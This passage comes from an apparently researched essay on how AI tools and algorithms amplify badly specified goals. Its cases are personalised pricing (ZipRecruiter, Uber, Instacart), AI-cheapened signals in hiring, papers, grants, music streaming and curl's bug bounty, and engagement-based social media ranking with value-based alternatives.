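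The share of firms buying stayed at about 12%, so personalisation brought in hardly any extra customers. ZipRecruiter would gain less than $8, and customers would lose about $24, for each firm that reached the payment page.

CCIA, a technology industry association, cites the experiment as showing that more than 60% of individual consumers "actually pay less under personalization". But the customers were firms, and most of them would not have bought at all. More importantly, "less" here means less than $327, a calculated price that ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every personalised price in the first experiment's calculations was above the $99 that firms had been paying.

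ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499. With personalised prices capped at that level, consumer surplus was only 2% lower than at a single price of $327, and profit was still 8% higher. In a second experiment, new customers saw $99, $249 or a capped personalised price. Personalised prices earned $41.59 per firm, compared with $37.79 at $249, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Consumer surplus was an estimated 11% lower with personalised prices than at $249.

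As with the German petrol stations, the pricing tool changed but the goal did not, so the experiment is a useful test of whether better tools amplify the harm from a badly specified goal. On these estimates, the tool made the pursuit of profit more costly for customers as a group, by an amount that depended heavily on the cap. But customers would lose more from a higher price for everyone than from personalisation. Judging by the purchase rates in the first experiment, raising the price from $99 to $327 for everyone would cost customers roughly $40 per firm, compared with a further $24 from personalisation. ZipRecruiter actually raised its price to $249 for everyone after the first experiment.

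Some customers, often the smaller firms, would benefit from personalised prices. Firms willing to pay a lot typically had about 20 employees, and those willing to pay little had about 10. Dubé and Misra show that personalised prices can be better than a single price of $327 if the welfare measure gives extra weight to customers with little surplus. Whether they are an improvement therefore depends on how much one cares about equality between firms.

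They also simulated laws that would let ZipRecruiter use only some of its data. Customers always did worse than at $327, and in several cases they did even worse than when ZipRecruiter used all its data. *Personalised Pricing* argues that finer personalisation generally shifts gains from consumers to sellers. That seems right as a tendency, but banning the use of one type of data could leave customers worse off.

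### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

Uber used to charge British passengers by distance and time and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when it raised fares. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Uber now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using location, time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that it doesn't disclose.

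Binns, Stein and colleagues at Oxford studied the change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). They analysed records of over 1.5 million trips from 258 drivers who had used their legal right to get a copy of their data from Uber.

Uber drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures include time spent waiting for a job. Uber prefers to exclude that time, and on that basis pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Dividing the first figure for each year by the second suggests that drivers were on a trip or on their way to one for about 60% of their working time before the change and 53% after it, so longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the fall from £22.20 to £19.06.

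That makes it harder to blame the pricing algorithm. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would lengthen waits under any pay formula. Binns and colleagues acknowledge they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting time. Uber's incentive is still misspecified, because drivers lose time and fuel while they wait, at almost no cost to Uber, so the company has little reason to limit the number of drivers.

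The evidence on how Uber divides fares is more direct. Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and made a loss on others. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, which doesn't show up in an average that counts every trip equally. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, but it gets £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 under a fixed 25%.

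After paying the driver, Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, a rise of 38%. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, part of the rise reflects general inflation.

An Uber spokesman had already responded to press reports that the company's share could reach 47%, saying that this was not true of the weekly average and that the share had been stable for many years. The study supports the claim of stability, but only for the average share. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average share for the week, but they still can't see its share of each trip.

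Of the 114 drivers with records for a full year both before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but it is smaller (8% compared with 14%), perhaps because only the 14% figure is adjusted for inflation.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict their pay. The researchers checked this with a statistical model that used more than 60 facts about each trip. When trained on 2022 trips, the model predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have. When trained on 2023 trips, it predicted 2024 pay about as well as earlier models had before the change. So the new formula made drivers' experience useless for predicting pay for a while, but they may be able to learn to predict it again.

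The 258 drivers are a small part of the roughly 100,000 in the UK, and people who sign up with an advocacy group may have had more problems than most. The study shows separate calculations for each trip, though it doesn't show that Uber would pay two drivers differently for the same trip at the same moment. But Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was working on targeting different trips to different drivers, based partly on their behaviour.

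American data shows a similar split. *FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. Some of the remainder probably went to fees and taxes. The averages combine years before and after Uber began setting pay by algorithm, so they give little evidence about the effect of that change.

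A platform can also limit its own pay formula. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studies what happened when Lyft, Uber's main American rival, guaranteed drivers minimum earnings and gave them clearer information about their pay. Drivers worked longer hours, spent more of them with passengers and earned more per hour. The guarantee and the clearer information each had its own effect.

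The paper suggests that such guarantees could replace minimum pay laws. The evidence doesn't quite support this, since a company can withdraw a voluntary guarantee when drivers become easy to find. But the result shows that a rule that protects drivers can also benefit the platform.

### The Instacart tests

In 2022 the American grocery delivery company Instacart bought Eversight, whose software lets shops experiment with prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests that the think tank ran with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation. In September 2025 volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data.

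About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and never more than 23% above it. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The price of a whole basket differed by about 7%.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it always paid the high prices and would otherwise have paid the low ones. If prices were assigned at random, most families would pay some of each.

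The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, sex, race or income. They also found none with how often shoppers had used Instacart, where they had asked about it. This fits Instacart's reply that it ran the tests for ten retailers and assigned customers at random, without using personal data. The tests are therefore not evidence of personalised pricing, but they resemble the first step in the ZipRecruiter experiment, which set prices at random to learn how customers respond. A shop could use the results to set personal prices, or to find the highest price that most people accept.

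Instacart stopped the tests on 22 December 2025, the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*. It promised that two families who buy the same items from the same store at the same time will see the same prices. Shops can still charge different prices at different branches, and Instacart will continue to offer promotions and discounts. Instacart had earlier told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

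### Who gains from a tailored offer

The dispute is partly about whether a single price excludes many poorer people, whom tailored discounts could serve. CCIA argues that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes and that sellers with imperfect data set prices cautiously, so buyers keep some of the gain. In the ZipRecruiter case, caution left customers with most of their surplus, but the number served didn't rise. To settle the question in another market, we would need to know how many people buy under a single price and under tailored prices.

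The reason someone will pay more also matters. A wealthy shopper may not care about the price, while a shopper without a car may have only one delivery service available. Both keep buying when the price rises, so a model trained only on purchases may charge both more. Similarly, a model trained only on which trips drivers accept may offer less to a driver who takes low-paid trips because the rent is due.

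Competition can protect such people if they have alternatives. CCIA cites theoretical work in which rivals identify each other's customers and offer them discounts, which pushes prices down. Competition protects people less when no rival can serve them or when they never learn of a rival's offer. An AI agent that compares offers for the buyer might help.

Another protection is to let customers choose which group the seller puts them in. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026) shows that if they can do this before the seller sets its prices, nobody pays more than the single price that would earn the seller the most, and the seller earns no more than it would by charging everyone that price. In the three-buyer example, the first buyer would never pay more than $60. ZipRecruiter's customers had little chance to choose their group, because they couldn't see each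 other's prices and false answers would have brought them less suitable applicants.

Regulators may be able to tell whether price discrimination hurt consumers without knowing every customer's willingness to pay. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) derives the largest and smallest change in consumer surplus consistent with observed market data. If both are negative, consumers lost. In practice, the data are hard to get because sellers usually keep them private. As of April 2026, Mondaq's *Surveillance Pricing* described many concerns about individual pricing as largely speculative, because it was unclear how many businesses did it.

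### What disclosure laws do

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025, after surviving a challenge on free speech grounds. A business that sets a price using an algorithm and a consumer's personal data must display this notice near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Prices that respond only to general demand or supply need no notice. Mondaq's *Your Data, Your Price* lists further exceptions, including one for ride-hailing companies that use location data only to calculate fares from distance and time.

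Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. She must first send a letter giving the company time to comply, and can then seek up to $1,000 per violation. In January 2026 she wrote to Instacart with concerns about its price differences and the clarity of its notices, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*.

So far the law's most visible result is the notice, which now appears on food delivery apps. There is little evidence that it has changed what anyone pays. Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice doesn't show which data the company used or whether it raised or lowered the price, and it's unclear what shoppers could do about it. If Instacart's account of its tests is accurate, the law wouldn't have covered them, because the prices were random and used no personal data. Instacart ended the tests after bad publicity.

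Lawmakers have since moved towards bans. The New York state legislature passed one in June 2026. In November, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to prohibit businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Seattle had passed a similar ban in October.

The New York City bill allows genuine discounts and loyalty programmes. This protects cheaper tickets for students, but it may leave a way around the ban. A shop that lists an item at $5 and sends each customer a different coupon worth up to $1 is in effect charging personal prices between $4 and $5. Whether the bill prevents this will depend largely on how strictly the city interprets the requirement that discounts be "legitimate and transparent".

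These rules cover customer prices, not workers' pay. A Colorado law, which Binns and colleagues cite as an example of transparency, requires ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. This is probably more useful than New York's notice, because a driver who sees a bad offer can turn it down, at least if another offer is likely to come soon.

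## Records from institutions that relied on effort being costly

Many institutions reward people for submitting work, such as a cover letter, a research paper, a song or a software bug report. The work used to take time, so employers or editors could learn something from someone's willingness to do it. AI now does much of it in seconds, but the rewards have mostly stayed the same. If results get worse, AI is an obvious possible cause, although other things changed in the same years.

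### What employers learn from a letter

Suppose a job is worth 3 units of effort to any applicant. A good cover letter takes a strong applicant 1 unit to write and a weak applicant 5, because the weak applicant needs much longer to work out what the employer wants. If employers hire people who send good letters, a strong applicant gains 2 by writing one and a weak applicant would lose 2. Only strong applicants write, so employers can hire by letter even if they have no other use for the letters. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of *signalling* in 1973.

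If AI cuts both costs to 0.1, a letter that gets the job leaves either kind of applicant with a gain of 2.9, so everyone writes one. If half the applicants are strong, an employer who hires by letter gets a strong worker half the time instead of every time. Once employers realise this, they have to choose in some other way.

The signal depended on the difference in effort between strong and weak applicants. If AI had cut that effort to 0.2 for strong applicants and 4 for weak ones, weak applicants would still have stayed away and strong ones would have saved most of their effort. The economist Bo Cowgill makes a similar point in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, on the podcast Empiricrafting. He says AI makes signals less informative under some conditions and reveals skill more clearly under others.

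The old rule was always misspecified, because it rewarded letters when the aim was to select for ability. The effort of writing limited the damage, much as the cost of labour once limited surveillance. But it also kept out some strong applicants. One who writes in a second language, for example, may also face a cost of 5, and would not have applied under the old rule.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

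In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect in the records of Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal. In April 2023 the website added an AI tool that writes the proposal, and employers can't see who used it.

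The two economists had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they addressed the details of the job. They measured effort by how long each applicant took to apply after opening the job post.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut as effective as a clearly better proposal | $26 | $15 |
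| Average winning price | $113 | $108 |
| Share of jobs with a hire (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Job completion rate (before = 1) | 1 | 0.99 |

The later scores and the $15 figure come from March 2024 onwards. "Clearly better" means better by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much scores vary.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent more time on a proposal got higher scores for it and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They spent only 1.5 minutes on average, but that was enough effort to be informative. With the website's AI tool, the average score rose to 11.9, and proposals that took more time scored lower. In the later period, the scores no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well.

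The time workers spent on the page was still informative, but employers can't see it. If the website started showing it to them, workers could leave the page open for a few extra minutes, so it probably wouldn't stay useful for long.

Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT, then simulated that market without any proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers' total gains fell by 4%, while employers gained slightly because they paid less. In the real market, employers still gave proposals some weight.

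The recorded outcomes changed much less. The completion rate fell by only about 1%, whereas we would expect more unfinished jobs if employers had hired far weaker workers. AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their work, which would hide the loss. Employers in the simulation also rely more on price, but in the real data the share of jobs going to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%. This drop is hard to interpret because each job had twice as many bidders.

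*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses data from the same website and also finds that letters became less informative, but it finds no evidence that matching rates or wages changed. So AI clearly weakened a signal here, but the harm to hiring is still mostly a prediction.

Applicants did lose out in a measurable way. Their chance of success with each application fell by more than half. With AI, the average time per application also fell, from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes, but the number of applications rose by a larger proportion. As a group, applicants therefore spent more time competing for the same work, very roughly 68 minutes per job, up from 43.

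The benefits for weaker writers also seem limited. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters in which language models improved the letters of weaker applicants the most but did not get them more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Similarly, employers on Freelancer.com had paid more for proposals that addressed the job, but not measurably more for good English and other general qualities.

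### Papers and grant applications

Scientists get jobs and funding partly for publishing papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Scientists who began drafting with language models then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex language used to go with better papers, but among papers written with AI it went with worse ones, so an editor who still took sophisticated prose as a good sign would be misled.

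The researchers inferred the use of AI from the text, and scientists chose when to start using it. Some may have started because they had several finished projects to write up, in which case AI didn't cause the whole increase. The extra papers do harm only to the extent that weak ones take up reviewers' time or help someone get a job, and these effects are harder to count than papers.

This case also has the best evidence that AI helps people working in a second language. The largest increases were among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom have to publish in English. Their research may be as good as before and take less time to write up. The clue to quality that editors have lost was partly a test of English.

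Grant applications present a similar problem. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which fund much of American medical research, announced a limit on applications. The agency had seen lead researchers submit large numbers of them, some possibly written with AI, and worried about the strain on reviewers (NIH, 2025). There was evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications.

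Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year, including renewals and resubmissions. According to Ohio State University's *NIH policy update*, the limit doesn't apply to certain training grants or to conference grants. NIH also rejects applications that AI has substantially written. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, NIH uses detection software to help find them.

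The cap doesn't require anyone to determine who used AI. It also gives researchers a reason to be selective, because using one of their six places for a weak idea leaves one fewer for a better one. Each application therefore again indicates what its author thinks is worth proposing.

But the cap affects only researchers who submit more than six applications a year, and NIH says there are relatively few of them. If thousands of others go from one application to three, reviewers will have far more to read without anyone exceeding the cap. The cap may also hold back a productive laboratory with seven good ideas. NIH's notice is evidence of the volume of applications and of the agency's concern about it, but it is not evidence that reviewers made worse decisions or that mass-produced applications won funding.

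### Songs that bots listen to

Music streaming services typically put royalties into a common pool and divide it in proportion to streams, which is why the law firm Venable (2026) considers them especially vulnerable to fake listeners. If bots produce 8% of streams and go undetected, real musicians lose 8% of the pool.

The effort of making music used to limit streaming fraud, in which bots play songs to collect royalties. Bots with only ten songs have to play each one a suspicious number of times, but spreading the plays across 100,000 songs makes them harder to notice. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with this kind of fraud. They alleged that his bots had played hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times and earned more than $10 million in royalties.

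The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 60,000 a year later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026). By April 2026 the number was almost 75,000, or 44% of all new tracks, as TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) reports. These numbers imply that AI tracks added to uploads of other music, which hardly changed, at roughly 90,000 to 95,000 a day.

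Few people listen to these tracks. Deezer found that much of this music was essentially spam, according to GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025). Deezer (2025) calls fraud "the main driver" of fully AI-generated uploads. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of such tracks were fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams on the service (Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*).

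Most of the fraud on Deezer used music that was not fully AI-generated. AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of all streams. If 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent streams of AI tracks made up 0.9% to 2.6% of all streams, or about a tenth to a third of the 8% that were fraudulent overall. The figures don't show whether total fraud has increased, because some fraudsters may have switched from other music to AI tracks.

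Deezer leaves fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and pays no royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent. This should protect most of the royalty pool. Uploads still kept rising, perhaps because sending the same track to every streaming service costs almost nothing and some may still pay. Deezer also sells its detection technology to others, so it has some incentive to describe the problem as large.

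AI has probably made it cheaper to exploit an old flaw in how services share royalties, and the US case suggests how. The Deezer figures mainly show higher volume, along with fraud that the service largely knows how to withhold payment for. They don't include fraud that the service fails to detect.

### Bug reports at curl

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs in about thirty billion installations, by its developers' estimate. The project used to pay people who found real security flaws. During 2025 and early 2026 it received so many worthless AI-written reports that it ended the payments on 1 February 2026.

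Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, had tried milder measures first, as the Linux news site LWN reports. He added a form that asked people whether they had used AI. After three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but the reports kept coming.

Of the cases so far, curl is probably the clearest example of amplification. The reward stayed the same, AI made it much easier to try for it, and the work of checking every report fell on the *maintainers*, the people who look after the code. A false report takes a few minutes at most to write, but a careful reply can take an expert hours.

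The effect of ending the payments is harder to determine. Reports became less frequent at first, but the project had switched reporting sites at the same time, so Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* didn't want to draw conclusions. In March the project went back to the old site, still without paying. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April it was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all of them involved AI, but 15% to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024 before the flood. In May reports arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

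Ending the payments therefore did not reduce the number of reports for long. It may have put off people who only wanted the money, but better AI tools explain the improvement in quality at least as well. People from more than 20 other software projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their payments at the same time.

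If the project receives four to five times as many reports and the same share is correct, it also learns of four to five times as many real flaws. Stenberg expected about 50 in all of 2026 but had counted 81 by November. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst in years, which under rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The project's own scans with AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in about ten months (Stenberg). These benefits are large, at least if maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers with the same tools find them.

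The maintainers' time became the bottleneck. In July 2026 they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month and rested. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Customers with paid support contracts could still get help, but no other company bought a contract. At the rate reported in May, the project would have received at least 30 reports during the break, about five of them real.

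The maintainers feared that all of these would arrive in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, and one identified a genuine but minor flaw (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). Seven is close to the normal weekly number, so the missing reports seem to have disappeared or gone elsewhere instead of piling up. This was good for the maintainers, but some real flaws may have stayed in the program longer.

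By autumn the project was under pressure again. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. More than 90% of recent reports were below high severity, so the new rule could spread much of the work if enough people volunteer.

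Besides money, the finder of a confirmed flaw can claim credit for it, and the flaw gets a public identifier called a CVE. One person spent months trying to get a CVE for a bug that curl had fixed in December 2025, until the organisation that handles such disputes refused in June. Stenberg complains that AI models find strange combinations of options that hardly anyone would use. A report like that can be correct and still make nobody safer, while every CVE creates work for security teams around the world. The count of confirmed flaws is another proxy for security, and more accurate AI tools won't fix this problem.

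### When trying costs almost nothing

Paying only for checked results was not enough to solve the problem for curl, which already paid only people who had found real flaws. Adapting the numbers from the signalling example shows why.

Suppose a reward of 3 goes to any submission that passes a check. Strong participants pass 90% of the time and weak ones 10%. With AI, a submission costs 0.1, so a weak participant can expect to gain 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and will try. At the old cost of 5, or even at 0.5, the same person would not have tried. The institution pays for few of these weak participants' submissions, but people still have to spend time checking all of them.

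A deposit could restore the difference. If everyone who submits must put down 0.5 and loses it when the submission fails, a weak participant can expect to lose 0.25, while a strong one can still expect to gain 2.55. An ordinary fee of 0.5 would also deter weak participants, but strong ones would pay it every time instead of only when they fail.

Neither curl nor NIH charges a deposit, so their records can't show whether one would work. A deposit could put off honest people who have little money or are unsure of what they have found. An institution that keeps the deposits of those it rejects also has a reason to reject more people. Identity checks would avoid both problems and make bans harder to evade. But most people who report flaws to curl have never reported to it before, so a check would reveal little about how reliable they are. Many also use pseudonyms, so requiring a check might lose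 the project some good reports.

For hiring, Galdin and Silbert suggest screening methods that AI can't easily manipulate, or contracts that encourage short trial jobs so that employers can learn from the work itself. But someone has to pay for each trial, and an employer with 63 applicants can't try them all, so it would still need a cheap way to decide who gets one.

Software projects have an advantage because they can test a reported flaw by running code. Stenberg asks people to include a small program that triggers the flaw they describe. AI can write such a program easily, but the program will only work if the flaw exists, so a false report still takes more work to make convincing than a true one. Maintainers can run the program in much less time than they need to read a long report, though they still have to decide whether the flaw would ever affect a real user.

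## Audits and experiments on social media feeds

The accounts a social media user follows often post far more than she can read, so the platform has to choose what she sees first. Most large platforms choose by predicting engagement.

### How a feed scores a post

For each post, the platform's software predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the platform has set, and adds up the results:

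score = weight of a like × chance of a like + weight of a reply × chance of a reply + …

In April 2023 Twitter's formula covered ten types of engagement, including spending at least two minutes on a tweet, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is an insult that will probably start an argument, and post B is good news from a friend.

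| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Engagement score | Value score | Engagement + ½ × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 1.05 | −1 | 0.55 |
| B | 12% | 2% | 0.32 | +1 | 0.82 |

Post A ranks first on engagement alone. The *value score* rates how well a post fits a value, here civility. If the platform adds half of the value score to the engagement score, post B ranks first.

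The order depends heavily on the weights. B overtakes A only if the value score has a weight above about 0.37, so a platform could give civility a weight of 0.1 without changing the order. B would also come first without a value score if replies had slightly less weight than likes.

Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) notes that platforms rank posts by engagement but also use surveys, moderation and signals that push some posts down. Most of these additions concern what is good for the individual user, and the ranking formula has no term for effects on society.

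### Facebook's points for connection

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would promote "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family. The company was trying to reward something closer to connection than time spent was. The Wall Street Journal described the scoring in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare was worth five points, and a substantial comment was worth 30.

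Comments are a sensible proxy for connection between friends, but political insults attract comments too. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news. European political parties told the company that they had become more negative in response. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%.

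Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like it existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that the formula rewarded parties for going negative. The documents are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the parties were describing their own behaviour and had a reason to blame the algorithm. In August 2021, shortly before the documents came out, Facebook had said it would give less weight to likely comments and shares when ranking political posts.

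### Twitter's choices and its users' choices

Outside researchers can test engagement ranking by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the first ten from a chronological feed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

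Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other party, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The largest difference was in the anger of political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations. Very roughly, if you drew one political tweet from each feed, the one from Twitter's ranking would be angrier about 70% of the time. Users also felt worse about the other party after reading the tweets it selected, by 0.17 standard deviations.

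When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like those shown, users rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the engagement feed's political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so time spent seems to be a particularly poor proxy for what people want from political content.

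Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the same tweets, made up of the ten each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other party and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want to see can thus remove some of the harm to the user, but not necessarily the harm to others. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell a lot without the feed becoming more one-sided.

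The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have chosen more civil posts from the other side. The chronological feed also doesn't show exactly what Twitter would be like without AI ranking, because creators had been adapting to the ranking for years. If they had learned to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in both feeds, and the comparison would understate the harm.

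Later studies of X (formerly Twitter) point in a similar direction, but not on every outcome. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current political news in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on *affective polarization*, or hostility towards the opposing party. In August 2026, Stanford HAI reported on a new study which found that X's "For You" feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

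### From a survey question to a score

To add a value to the formula, engineers need a number for each post. Stanford HAI proposes borrowing from social scientists, who have spent decades working out how to measure things like distrust or support for violence. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure that social scientists have already tested.
2. Turn its definitions into instructions for a language model, which then rates posts.
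3. Check the model's ratings against those of trained people.
4. Add the rating to the ranking formula.

The article gives sample instructions for rating a message's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3. A message gets a 3 if it supports violence, calls the other party names and uses emotion or exaggeration. It gets a 2 if it doesn't support violence but does either of the other two things, and a 1 if it does none of them. A message that calmly recommends violence, without insults or exaggeration, fits none of these ratings. The language model would probably give it a reasonable rating, but the example shows that even careful people can lose part of a value's meaning when they turn it into instructions.

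In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the method on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Science published a revised version in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including social distrust, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. About 11% of the posts participants saw before the intervention met this standard.

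A browser extension reordered the feed as people opened it, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. The study lasted ten days, and the feed stayed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of them. In a second experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. The remaining participants in each experiment kept their normal feed.

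People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. But the two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and produced opposite results, which strengthens the evidence for an effect. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards.

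Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth, two degrees out of 100, to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, which makes it sound more impressive. Cutting exposure to hostile posts by 91% had about as much effect as raising it by 23%. This is a little odd, but chance could explain it, given the wide intervals.

The preprint found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But in the published version, people with the cleaner feed apparently spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A platform that sells ads by the impression would care more about the lost time than about the higher engagement rates.

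The preprint also offers a clue to why engagement ranking promotes hostility. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds more widely, a platform could reduce hostility within political content with little loss of engagement, but would lose more by reducing political content overall.

### Nineteen sliders

A feed could take into account many things besides hostility between parties. Martin Saveski, a lead author on the study, says in the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) that the same approach could target well-being, mental health or civic engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to cover human values in general, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes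 caring, tradition, achievement, wealth and pleasure. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the sum of each rating times its weight. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3. GPT-4o's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical human rater's were.

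The scale is flawed, however, because it gives a 0 for caring both to posts unrelated to caring and to posts that mock people who care. Raising the caring slider therefore can't move a mocking post below a weather report, though another slider might.

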